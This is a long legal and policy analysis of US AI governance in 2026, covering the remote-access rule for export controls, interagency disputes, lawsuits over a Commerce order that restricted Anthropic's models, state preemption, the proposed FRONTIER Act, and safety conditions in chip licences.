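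The Entity List has its own procedure for disagreements. A committee that Commerce chairs, and on which State and Defense have votes, must vote on a proposal within 30 days. A department that loses can appeal to the same upper bodies that hear licence disputes, and finally to the president. But the 30 days begin only when the chair circulates the proposal. Press accounts of the Megaspeed dispute describe arguments between officials, not a committee vote. Kessler reportedly told colleagues that the decision was Lutnick's, according to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*.

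This gives Commerce more power to block a restriction than it has under the voting rules alone. By November it had not added any company to the Entity List for more than a year, according to a CNN report summarised in Republic World's *US Treasury Secy Confronts Commerce Secy*. It did not act against Megaspeed until 23 November, 18 days after the Oval Office meeting, according to Freedom Bunker's *Lutnick Backs Out Of Nvidia Hearing, Then Backs In* (2026). The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that Lutnick has agreed to answer questions from the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December.

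Treasury may have won the argument over the remote-access rule, but it isn't guaranteed a say in how Commerce applies it. Commerce can extend the rule's licence requirement to more countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). As long as Rubio holds both jobs, Commerce has to consult only him. If departments disagree about a licence under the rule, the dispute goes to committees in which Treasury cannot vote.

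### One department with three jobs

Commerce restricts exports through BIS, but it also promotes them, and it tests AI models through CAISI. In its statement on the remote-access rule, Commerce addressed both export roles, saying the United States was committed to spreading American technology abroad for legitimate commercial purposes while preventing its use against national security. On the day of the announcement, Trump said of less advanced chips that "selling the other chips is a good thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

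According to licensing figures released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had by 11 May 2026 approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested. The Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that 150,000 of them were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military.

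If every approved chip counts as an H200, the total is about 1,160 times the computing power that the November rule lets a foreign data centre rent to restricted companies without a licence. The approved sales went through individual review and carried security conditions, so the two policies are less inconsistent than that figure suggests. Approval also doesn't mean the chips were shipped, and Nvidia said it had made only limited shipments and had now stopped. Still, a Chinese company could get permission to own many more chips than it could rent without a licence.

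These figures also make it harder to describe the dispute as a cautious Treasury opposing a Commerce Department that wanted sales. On 20 November, Bessent said that sales of older chips to China needed no further restrictions. He and Lutnick had disagreed about remote access and Megaspeed, not about every chip. The Defense Department could have objected to any of the 21 applications behind the figures, but the published totals do not show whether it did.

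One argument for keeping all three jobs in one department is that an official who knows what a sale is worth, what a model can do and who the buyer is can settle a trade-off without a meeting of four secretaries. But the other departments may never learn of the trade-off, just as CAISI's early results on DeepSeek-R1 stayed inside Commerce for months. If CAISI found a foreign developer's model dangerous while Commerce was considering a large chip sale to that developer, State and Defense would have to rely on Commerce to tell them about the finding.

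### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump created a new coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* also names the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) adds Bessent and Vice President Vance. None of those named comes from Commerce.

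The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. The report is due on 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement. The Force will also examine how the government learns about AI incidents and could respond to them under existing law, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

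These descriptions do not include any power for the Force to grant a licence or overrule BIS. It could still become the place where departments argue about AI before going to the president, and it includes Treasury and the intelligence agencies, which have no vote on export licences. But it would not be neutral, since Caputo and Curi report that Clayton and Bessent had both pressed Lutnick and Kessler to act on suspected chip diversion. The Force was a month old when that dispute reached the Oval Office, and press accounts of the meeting do not describe it as having any part in the decision.

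### Two other ways of settling disputes

The federal government has more structured procedures for some other disputes that mix security and business. For example, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American companies. Treasury chairs it, and the other eight voting members are Commerce, Defense, State, Energy, Justice, Homeland Security, the US Trade Representative and the White House science office.

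CFIUS has 45 days for a first review and another 45 for an investigation, with 15 more in extraordinary cases. The director of national intelligence must assess the threat within the first 30 days, and Treasury appoints a lead agency with relevant expertise. If the members want to block a purchase or cannot agree, the president has 15 days to decide. In December 2024 they could not agree on Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, and President Biden blocked it 11 days later. (President Trump allowed a revised deal in 2025.)

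The other procedure is the White House's review of draft regulations. Under Executive Order 12866 of 1993, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs normally has 90 days to examine an important rule, including the agency's estimate of its costs and benefits. Other agencies can comment, and the president or vice president can settle conflicts that the office cannot resolve. If the office sends a draft back, it must explain why in writing.

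An agency can avoid a written explanation by withdrawing its own draft. Commerce submitted a rule on chip exports in late February 2026, and the rule disappeared from the review office's website in March without a written explanation, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. An American official told Reuters that it was only an early draft. Tom's Hardware suspected that officials disagreed about how to balance security against American influence in the AI market.

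| Question | Disputed export licence | Is-informed letter | CFIUS | White House review of regulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long can it take? | 90 days to a decision or referral, with pauses | It takes effect at once | 105 days, then 15 for the president | Normally 90 days, with extensions |
| What reasons do companies get? | The legal basis and, where security allows, the specific considerations | In June, a stated danger without published evidence | Unclassified evidence before the president blocks a deal | The published rule and its explanation |
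| What technical evidence is required? | None from a safety body | None from a safety body | A threat assessment by the intelligence director | An analysis of costs and benefits |
| Who can appeal? | The applicant, within Commerce; an outvoted department, to the president | The company can apply for a licence or sue | The buyer, in court, mainly on procedure | Agencies, to the president or vice president |

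An ordinary licence applicant gets better treatment than Anthropic did in June. Before refusing a licence, BIS must send the applicant a notice that gives its legal grounds, lists any changes that might lead it to reconsider, and names an official who can discuss the case. The applicant has 20 days to respond and, if the refusal becomes final, 45 days to appeal.

Foreign buyers have a stronger right to see the government's case. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled that a company must be able to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it before the president takes away its property. Congress has otherwise barred courts from reviewing the president's decision to block a purchase.

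CFIUS can suspend a purchase while it investigates, so officials don't have to finish an investigation before acting, which would be too slow for a dangerous jailbreak. A similar procedure for AI models would have let officials restrict Fable 5 on 12 June and then given the departments a fixed period to test the model and vote. Anthropic would have seen the unclassified evidence. The period would need to be much shorter than the 105 days CFIUS allows, since Anthropic and the government settled the matter in 18 days.

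## What Congress, the courts and the states can decide

Congress could set a fixed procedure for reviewing AI models, like the one for foreign purchases of American companies. Without one, a company that objects to an export order has to negotiate with officials or sue, and judges can review very little of what BIS does. States can write their own safety rules in the meantime, but only where federal law does not preempt them.

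### Why courts rarely review export controls

Companies usually challenge federal agencies' decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires most agencies to invite public comment before issuing a rule and lets courts overturn decisions that are arbitrary or lack evidence. Section 1762 of ECRA exempts export controls from most of that Act. A company therefore cannot win just by showing that BIS had weak evidence or gave no good reason for changing its policy. Defenders of the exemption usually argue that export decisions depend on secret intelligence and foreign policy, which judges know little about.

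A company can still argue that BIS went beyond the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution. The first claim is hard to win. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared claims of this kind to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS had put on the Entity List over alleged forced labour, failed with such a claim in the federal appeals court in Washington in 2022. It had to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers and ignored a clear, specific prohibition in the statute.

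The exemption may also deny companies the benefit of *Loper Bright* (2024), which requires courts to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to the agency. The Supreme Court based that ruling on the Administrative Procedure Act, including a section that does not apply to BIS's decisions under ECRA. A judge who thought BIS had probably misread ECRA might still have to uphold its decision because the mistake was not plain enough.

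### The lawsuit over the June letter

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June 2026, eleven days after a Commerce directive restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion's product depended on Anthropic's models and that its developers included Canadians working from Canada. Legion asked the federal court in Washington to cancel the directive and said it would seek an injunction.

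The complaint argues that Commerce exceeded its powers under ECRA. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives the main reason to think so. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, the version that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the EAR don't count that possibility as a release. Commerce might reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay answers that this kind of extraction is similarly laborious, and that BIS said in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release.

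Legion might have a stronger argument under section 4817, one of the two provisions Commerce cited, because it requires public notice and comment before the government identifies a technology to control. Commerce is not known to have done this for hosted AI models before June. Commerce could point to a 2018 notice in which BIS asked for comments on 14 broad categories of emerging technology, including AI. If a judge found that notice too general, Legion would meet the *Esquel* test's requirement of a specific command that Commerce ignored.

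Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to decide. But in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) the Supreme Court let a man continue his case after the government took him off its No Fly List, because the government had not shown that it would keep him off. Commerce expressly reserved the right to restore the licence requirement for Anthropic's models, which should help Legion. No ruling in Legion's case was publicly known by early December.

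Anthropic, which had the most direct interest in the order, did not join the suit and told The Next Web it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. A developer that needs officials' goodwill for its next release has good reason to negotiate rather than sue, so challenges may often come from customers, who know less about the government's evidence.

### Bernstein and code as speech

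The constitutional argument draws on 1990s lawsuits over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an export licence because encryption software counted as a munition, and he sued in 1995. When President Clinton moved such software under the Commerce Department's export controls, Bernstein challenged those too.

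In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to share ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Making him get a licence before publishing was therefore a prior restraint, a requirement to obtain permission before speaking. The encryption rules met none of the three conditions the Constitution sets for such a system: officials must decide quickly, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and the government must have to justify the restriction.

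*Bernstein* never became a binding precedent. The appeals court withdrew the ruling so that a larger group of judges could hear the case, and the government loosened the encryption rules in January 2000 before they heard it. Another appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the Constitution protects source code as speech. But in Washington, where Legion sued, a trial judge in *Karn* (1996) had allowed the government to control encryption code on a disk even though it let the same code leave the country in a printed book.

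These cases do not fit Fable 5 very well, because Anthropic was not trying to publish its code. Nobody reads model weights to learn what their author thinks, and the *Bernstein* majority left open whether even object code is expressive enough to count as speech. The stronger free-speech claim is about the model's answers, because the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive information since the 1960s, and the June order led Anthropic to cut off American customers as well as foreign ones. But it is still unclear whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they are, at an early stage of a case against Character Technologies.

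If the models' answers are speech, a court would probably ask whether the order restricted much more speech than security required. Legion could point out that the order covered every use of the models, from hacking to drafting a lease. The government would say that it was controlling a dangerous ability, not anyone's ideas, and would cite the Supreme Court's 2025 TikTok decision, which gave considerable weight to national security judgements. But that case involved a law passed by Congress, whereas the June order was a letter from one cabinet secretary.

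### A stronger case for controlling rented chips

BIS has a better legal argument for its November rule on remote access. ECRA covers transfers within a foreign country, which it defines to include a change in an item's use. According to WilmerHale, BIS reasons that a data centre makes such a transfer when it puts its chips to a prohibited use. So if a Malaysian company bought H200s to serve local banks and later rented them to a Chinese AI developer, BIS could say that the chips' end use had changed.

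That reasoning is weaker for a data centre operator that was already renting chips to Chinese companies when the rule took effect on 19 November, because its use of the chips has not changed. The rule gives such operators 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift. These operators would probably have the best case against the rule.

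A free speech argument would help the challengers less. Renting computing power resembles renting other industrial equipment, and the Chinese customers have no First Amendment rights when they operate outside the United States. A court would probably treat the rule as a control on equipment, although an American cloud company could argue that computing power is as necessary to making a model as paper is to printing a newspaper. No lawsuit against the rule was publicly known by early December. The rule is already in force, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January.

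BIS's own record may be the challengers' best evidence. From 2009 it advised companies that renting out computing power was not an export, and Congress passed ECRA in 2018 without mentioning remote access. In 2023 BIS acknowledged that China might get the equivalent of a supercomputer by renting one, and said it was still considering a response (Mondaq, *Throwing Away The Toaster*). It later supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it explicit power to control remote access. The bill's Senate sponsors said that ECRA does not explicitly address remote access (Sen. McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

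In 2000 the Supreme Court relied on a similar history to rule that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco. The agency had told Congress for decades that it lacked that power, and Congress had passed other tobacco laws on that understanding. BIS can answer that agencies often ask Congress to confirm a power they already have, because a clear statute prevents lawsuits. Its support for the bill is good evidence that it had doubts about its power, but under ECRA's narrow form of review, doubt about the agency's power usually works in the agency's favour.

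### What Congress is considering

Several bills would settle parts of these disputes, but Congress has little time left to pass them. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced.

| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | What it would settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House in January; not law | Whether BIS can control the use of American items over a network | Whether a hosted model is such an item, and when it is safe enough |
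| Chip Security Act | In talks over the annual defence bill | Whether exporters must be able to check where their chips are | What anyone may do with the chips |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | In the same talks | Whether officials may allow China to buy or rent the most advanced chips | Any standard for models |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July; under revision | Who can suspend a dangerous model, and which state laws survive | Whether Commerce can still use an export letter |

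The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would apply when a foreign person uses an American item remotely over a network and the Secretary of Commerce determines that this use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules but would not need their approval.

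The bill would remove most doubt about the November rule. If courts accepted that a hosted model is an item under ECRA, the bill would also support much of the legal theory behind the June letter. BIS could then write a rule requiring a licence for a query from AISI in London or from a European Commission official in Brussels. The bill would give export officials more power to restrict safety testing without defining when they should allow it.

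The chip bills have better prospects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. The revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Officials could no longer license those chips, so the committee disputes over whether to do so would end.

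### The federal frontier bill

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published on 4 June. The draft would have displaced, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two technology trade groups supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO union federation and several consumer groups objected to the state-law clause.

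The sponsors then split the draft into smaller bills. By September, several had cleared a House committee but none had reached a full House vote, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The sponsors put the frontier safety rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July.

US Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would correct two weaknesses in California's SB 53. Developers would have to report any unauthorised access to model weights, even if nobody was hurt. The heavier duties would also depend largely on spending, since the Act defines a large developer as one that over the past three years had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Z.ai's revenue is too low to trigger California's heavier duties but has already passed $50 million. Whether the Act covered it would depend on its spending and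 on whether its models took more than 10^26 operations to train.

However, the bill would handle efficiency gains badly. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and directs officials to consider better algorithms when they review it, but lets them only raise it, even though more efficient training calls for lowering it.

### When federal law displaces state safety rules

Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. In express pre-emption, Congress says which state laws it is displacing. ECRA expressly pre-empts state laws about foreign boycotts but not AI safety laws. In conflict pre-emption, federal law overrides a state law because nobody can obey both, or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

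Suppose a state required developers to wait 60 days after testing before releasing a model, and the White House wanted the model out sooner to stay ahead of China. The developer could obey both governments by waiting, because no federal rule orders anyone to release a model. Federal lawyers would have to argue that the delay obstructed a federal purpose. They could cite the legislative framework of March 2026, in which the White House asked Congress to displace state laws that go against the national strategy for "global AI dominance", according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). But that request suggests that no such law exists yet, so the waiting period would probably survive.

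Federal law would be more likely to override a state law that exposed secrets. If a state ordered developers to publish all their test results, and some came from the NSA's classified tests, publishing those results could break federal secrecy law. The state's order would then not apply to them. California and New York avoid the problem by allowing redactions, and California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

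States have less freedom in foreign affairs. In *Crosby* (2000) the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for doing business in Burma. Congress had given the president flexible powers over sanctions on Burma, and a fixed state penalty left him less to bargain with. ECRA gives the federal government similarly flexible control over exports, so courts would probably strike down a state law that banned Chinese nationals from using frontier models. A safety rule that treats all customers alike is much less likely to interfere with that control.

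*Garamendi* (2003) is a closer precedent for disclosure laws. California had required insurers to publish information about policies they sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. The president had agreed with Germany and other countries to settle claims through a voluntary commission. The Supreme Court struck down the law 5–4 because it undermined those agreements. The federal government could argue that state disclosure rules similarly disrupt its voluntary arrangements with AI developers.

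The comparison with *Garamendi* is weak at present because that case involved formal agreements with foreign governments, while the White House Accord is an agreement with companies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court also refused to let a presidential memorandum override state law without support from Congress. An agreement with Britain or China about how to test models or keep the results secret would give federal lawyers a stronger argument.

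SB 53 offers a way to prevent some conflicts. California's Office of Emergency Services can recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting safety incidents are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard then satisfies the state requirement, even if the federal standard does not require reports to California. The provision covers only incident reports, so a developer would still have to publish its risk framework.

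### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

After the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop the House's proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, President Trump tried to weaken those laws without waiting for Congress. On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some federal broadband money.

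The executive order directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that conflict with federal policy. It also called for a uniform federal framework, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. Executive orders direct federal officials but do not themselves repeal state laws. Lathrop GPM advised clients that state laws would remain enforceable until courts ruled or Congress acted.

The main lawsuit so far challenged a law about discrimination by algorithms, not a frontier safety law. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over the law, and the Justice Department joined the case, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. No federal lawsuit against SB 53 was publicly known by early December.

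In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement that federal law already displaces state laws like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to displace state law. A policy statement would not bind a court, though it might discourage a state from passing a law that it expects to defend for years.

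Political pressure has had more visible results. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia won a state Senate seat in November and plans to try again.

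The FRONTIER Act would settle more than the executive order can. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says this clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. But California could argue that SB 53 is not "new", because it took effect before the bill was written.

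Trahan proposed a different approach on 19 November, under which federal rules would set a minimum and more protective state laws would survive. If Congress required incident reports within seven days, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour limit, but the federal deadline would replace California's 15 days. It would be harder to judge whether a state law is more protective if it has a shorter deadline but covers fewer incidents. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wants one national standard, but a federal minimum would still let state laws differ. Keith reports that Fiefia objects to any freeze on state law because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

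### A statutory process for blocking unsafe models

After the June order, Anthropic asked for a transparent statutory process for blocking unsafe releases. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has similarly called for government authority to halt AI models that pose catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act contains the most developed proposal.

Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill sets the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as SB 53. The secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could act at once if the danger was too close to wait. The secretary would have to explain the basis for the order and the conditions for ending it. The developer could then ask for a fast hearing.

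These steps would supply most of the safeguards that the judges found missing in *Bernstein*.

| Safeguard | Encryption rules in *Bernstein* | June 2026 letter | FRONTIER Act order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | None once a case reached the president | None | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one |
| Court review | None under the statute | Only for excess of power or constitutional claims | The federal court in Washington, then an appeal |
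| Who must justify the decision? | The applicant | The developer, by applying for a licence or suing | The Secretary of Commerce |

The time limits are not especially strict. A provisional order issued on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July, and a final order could then have run until 25 October, whereas the actual controls ended after 18 days. A developer would gain more from the written reasons and the hearing than from the deadlines.

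Officials might also have struggled to justify an order against Fable 5 under this standard. Unlike SB 53, the bill covers help with cyber weapons, but it excludes risks from information that people can find elsewhere in a similar form. Anthropic said Amazon's jailbreak had revealed only known vulnerabilities, which would support applying that exclusion. Its other main defence, that rival AI models could do the same, would not help, because the exclusion does not cover information available only from other foundation models.

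The proposal has a serious gap. Section 8 would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but Commerce could still send an export letter, as it did in June, on the ground that foreign military intelligence might obtain the model. The same secretary would control both powers and could choose the one with fewer procedural safeguards. Congress could close the gap by requiring a section 8 hearing whenever an export order depends on how well a model's safeguards work.

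The objection that a statutory process would be too slow applies to its ordinary rules, not to the emergency power, which the secretary could use before any hearing. Officials would have 180 days after the bill became law to write minimum requirements for developers' risk frameworks. The best open-weight models are only months behind the American frontier, so a comparable open model could be released before those requirements were ready, and no order to an American developer could recall it.

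A second objection is that the largest companies would capture the process. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation. Those organisations would depend on a few clients for their income, much as credit-rating agencies depended on the banks whose products they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. The bill would require them to show independence from the AI industry and would have Congress's auditors report on it every year, but they would still depend on the developers for income. The government could remove that dependence by choosing the verifier and charging the developer a fee.

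Companies could also try to use the process against one another. Amazon, which sells its own AI models, helped trigger the June order. A hearing would at least let the accused developer answer a rival's evidence.

The third objection is that an open process would teach attackers how to misuse a model. Publishing Amazon's technique in June, before Anthropic had blocked it, would have been reckless. But officials could have published the standard they applied and the type of danger they feared without describing the technique. Courts already examine classified evidence in private, and security researchers routinely withhold details of a software flaw until the maker fixes it. An emergency order could likewise include a public explanation, a sealed technical section and a date for reviewing what should stay secret.

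Trahan may go ahead in the new Congress without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes by 1 December. Her revised version of the bill would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes and overriding a veto takes 67 if all senators vote. The White House could well object, since in its March framework it opposed a new federal body with broad power to write AI rules, and the bill would give much of that power to a new under secretary of commerce.

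## Safety conditions in chip licences and agreements between governments

Even if Congress lets American officials suspend a dangerous model, they could not use that power against a developer in Hangzhou or Abu Dhabi. They can, however, influence that developer's access to chips. The United States could supply chips, or time on them, only to buyers who accept security and safety duties, so that one licence would serve both export control and safety policy. American chip rules already impose many conditions, but almost none concern the safety of the models that buyers train.

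### Condition, check and penalty

Suppose BIS licenses 5,000 H200s for a data centre in Malaysia on condition that no Chinese military company uses them. The condition works only if someone checks that the operator complies and BIS withholds something valuable when it doesn't.

A licence condition fails if the buyer can comply with it and still cause the harm it was meant to prevent. For example, a Malaysian company that rents out chips might turn away every military customer but serve a civilian laboratory that publishes a model able to plan cyberattacks. Licence conditions usually name forbidden customers and uses, because officials can check who owns a company more easily than they can assess how dangerous a model is.

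BIS needs the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a site in China. In October 2022 it announced that if a foreign government blocked a check for 60 days, it would put the buyer on a list of unverified companies, and that after another 60 days it could move the buyer to the Entity List. China then allowed more checks, and in August 2023 BIS took 27 Chinese organisations off the unverified list. The threat of losing supply can evidently secure inspections even in China, but inspectors cannot tell what chips are running by counting them.

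The penalty works only if the buyer has more to lose than to gain:

chance of being caught × value of the supply lost > gain from breaking the condition

If future chips are worth $500 million to the operator and breaking the condition would earn it $100 million, the operator has a financial reason to comply as long as the chance of being caught is above 20%. If Huawei could replace half of those chips, the operator would lose only $250 million, and the chance would have to be above 40%. Chips already delivered do not add to this loss, because BIS has no practical way to recover them. BIS therefore has the most leverage before a large sale.

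Officials must also be willing to impose the penalty. In the Megaspeed case, several departments wanted to act for months before Commerce did.

### What three American rules require

The 2025 Diffusion Rule came closest to an explicit exchange of ch
access for safety commitments. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's aim as giving advanced chips and models to buyers and countries that accepted "certain safety and security mitigations". In practice, these mitigations were mostly about security. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), officials would have weighed the destination, the amount of computing power or the performance of the model, and the security terms the recipient had agreed to.

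A data-centre operator could apply for a standing authorisation instead of a licence for each shipment, an option that BIS created in 2024 and the Diffusion Rule revised. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, the operator needed a record of meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards, or a credible plan to meet them. It also had to have no ties to foreign military and intelligence users and show respect for human rights. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 January 2026 as the start date for the baseline security duties, eight months after most of the rule was due to apply.

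BIS justified the Diffusion Rule partly on safety grounds, warning that a model trained on chemical or biological data could help non-experts make weapons by giving them protocols and troubleshooting advice. The rule controlled where companies stored the weights of closed models and who could obtain them, but it did not require developers to test whether their models gave such advice.

The January 2026 rule on the H200 has more detailed conditions. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or use up factory capacity needed for them. For each product, the computing power it ships to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. If companies shipped all 879,868 chips that BIS had approved by May, and all of them fell under this cap, American customers would need to have received about 1.76 million of the same products.

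The rule also requires "third-party testing", in which an independent American laboratory checks a sample of the chips to confirm their speed, memory and connections. The requirement does not include safety testing or any test of an AI model. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the laboratory to have no financial stake in the deal and can withdraw its qualification at any time.

The other conditions mostly concern customers. The buyer must screen its customers. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons uses, describe the buyer's physical security, and list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

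One condition could affect model safety indirectly. If the buyer rents out the chips, its customers may not transfer weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Suppose Moonshot trained a model on H200s in one of Alibaba's data centres and then published the weights for anyone to download. The rule does not specify whether publication counts as a transfer. If it does, the condition forbids the irreversible release that worries safety regulators. BIS could not recall the weights afterwards, but it could refuse to license further shipments.

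The November rule on remote access moves the checks from the buyer to the buyer's customers. An exporter must find out whether anyone from China or another restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls the data centre's customers. If the data centre's operator will not or cannot say, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule still applies after delivery, so an operator that later takes on Chinese customers may need a licence of its own.

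The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), four of those five were regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips while Chinese companies rented computing power in the region. Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports, the first of which were due on 1 December. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies, but the official summary of the rule names only the other five countries.

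| | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | H200 rule, January 2026 | Remote-access rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Never enforced, now rescinded | In force | In force, open for comment |
| Limit on quantity | 790 million TPP for most countries outside the closest allies | China gets at most half as much as US customers, product by product | Licence needed above 12 million TPP of service to covered companies |
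| Conditions against diversion | Worldwide licences; no foreign military ties for authorised data centres | No military use; customer checks; list of remote users | Customer checks; licences for five more countries; monthly reports |
| Conditions against theft | Physical, cyber and staff security; control of closed model weights | Description of physical security; limits on passing on trained weights | No security standard among its main conditions |
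| Conditions on model safety | None | None | None |

The November rule also removed the Diffusion Rule, including its data-centre authorisations, according to the National Law Review (2026). American chip policy then had stricter checks on who rents computing power but weaker requirements for protecting what they make with it. Weakening the requirements made little practical difference because BIS had never enforced the most detailed security duties.

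### How many chips the November limit allows

The H100 and H200 have the same TPP of 15,832, so the limit is the same for both. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre can serve covered companies with at most 757 of these chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an estimate of about 750. The limit for Nvidia's faster B200 is 333 chips.

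WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, noting that the Diffusion Rule would have let a company export more than twice that amount without a licence, as a small order. The rule's cap for each middle-tier country was about 50,000 chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

The limit covers all restricted customers together at one data centre, or across "linked" data centres that share work as one system. A Chinese developer could still rent 757 chips from each of four unconnected operators, or 3,028 in all, which at 40% of peak speed would perform 10^25 operations in about 97 days. The developer could hardly train a single large model that way without connecting the sites, and BIS might then treat them as linked. But the developer could run many smaller experiments or use the chips to answer its customers' questions.

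The rule covers more than renting out chips. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as explaining that a data centre also serves a Chinese company when the data centre's customer trains models for that company or provides models to it. So if a Singaporean developer rents 1,000 H100s and supplies its model to a bank in Shanghai, the chip exporter may need a licence. BIS has in effect made the supply of some foreign models a matter for export control, but it considers only who receives them.

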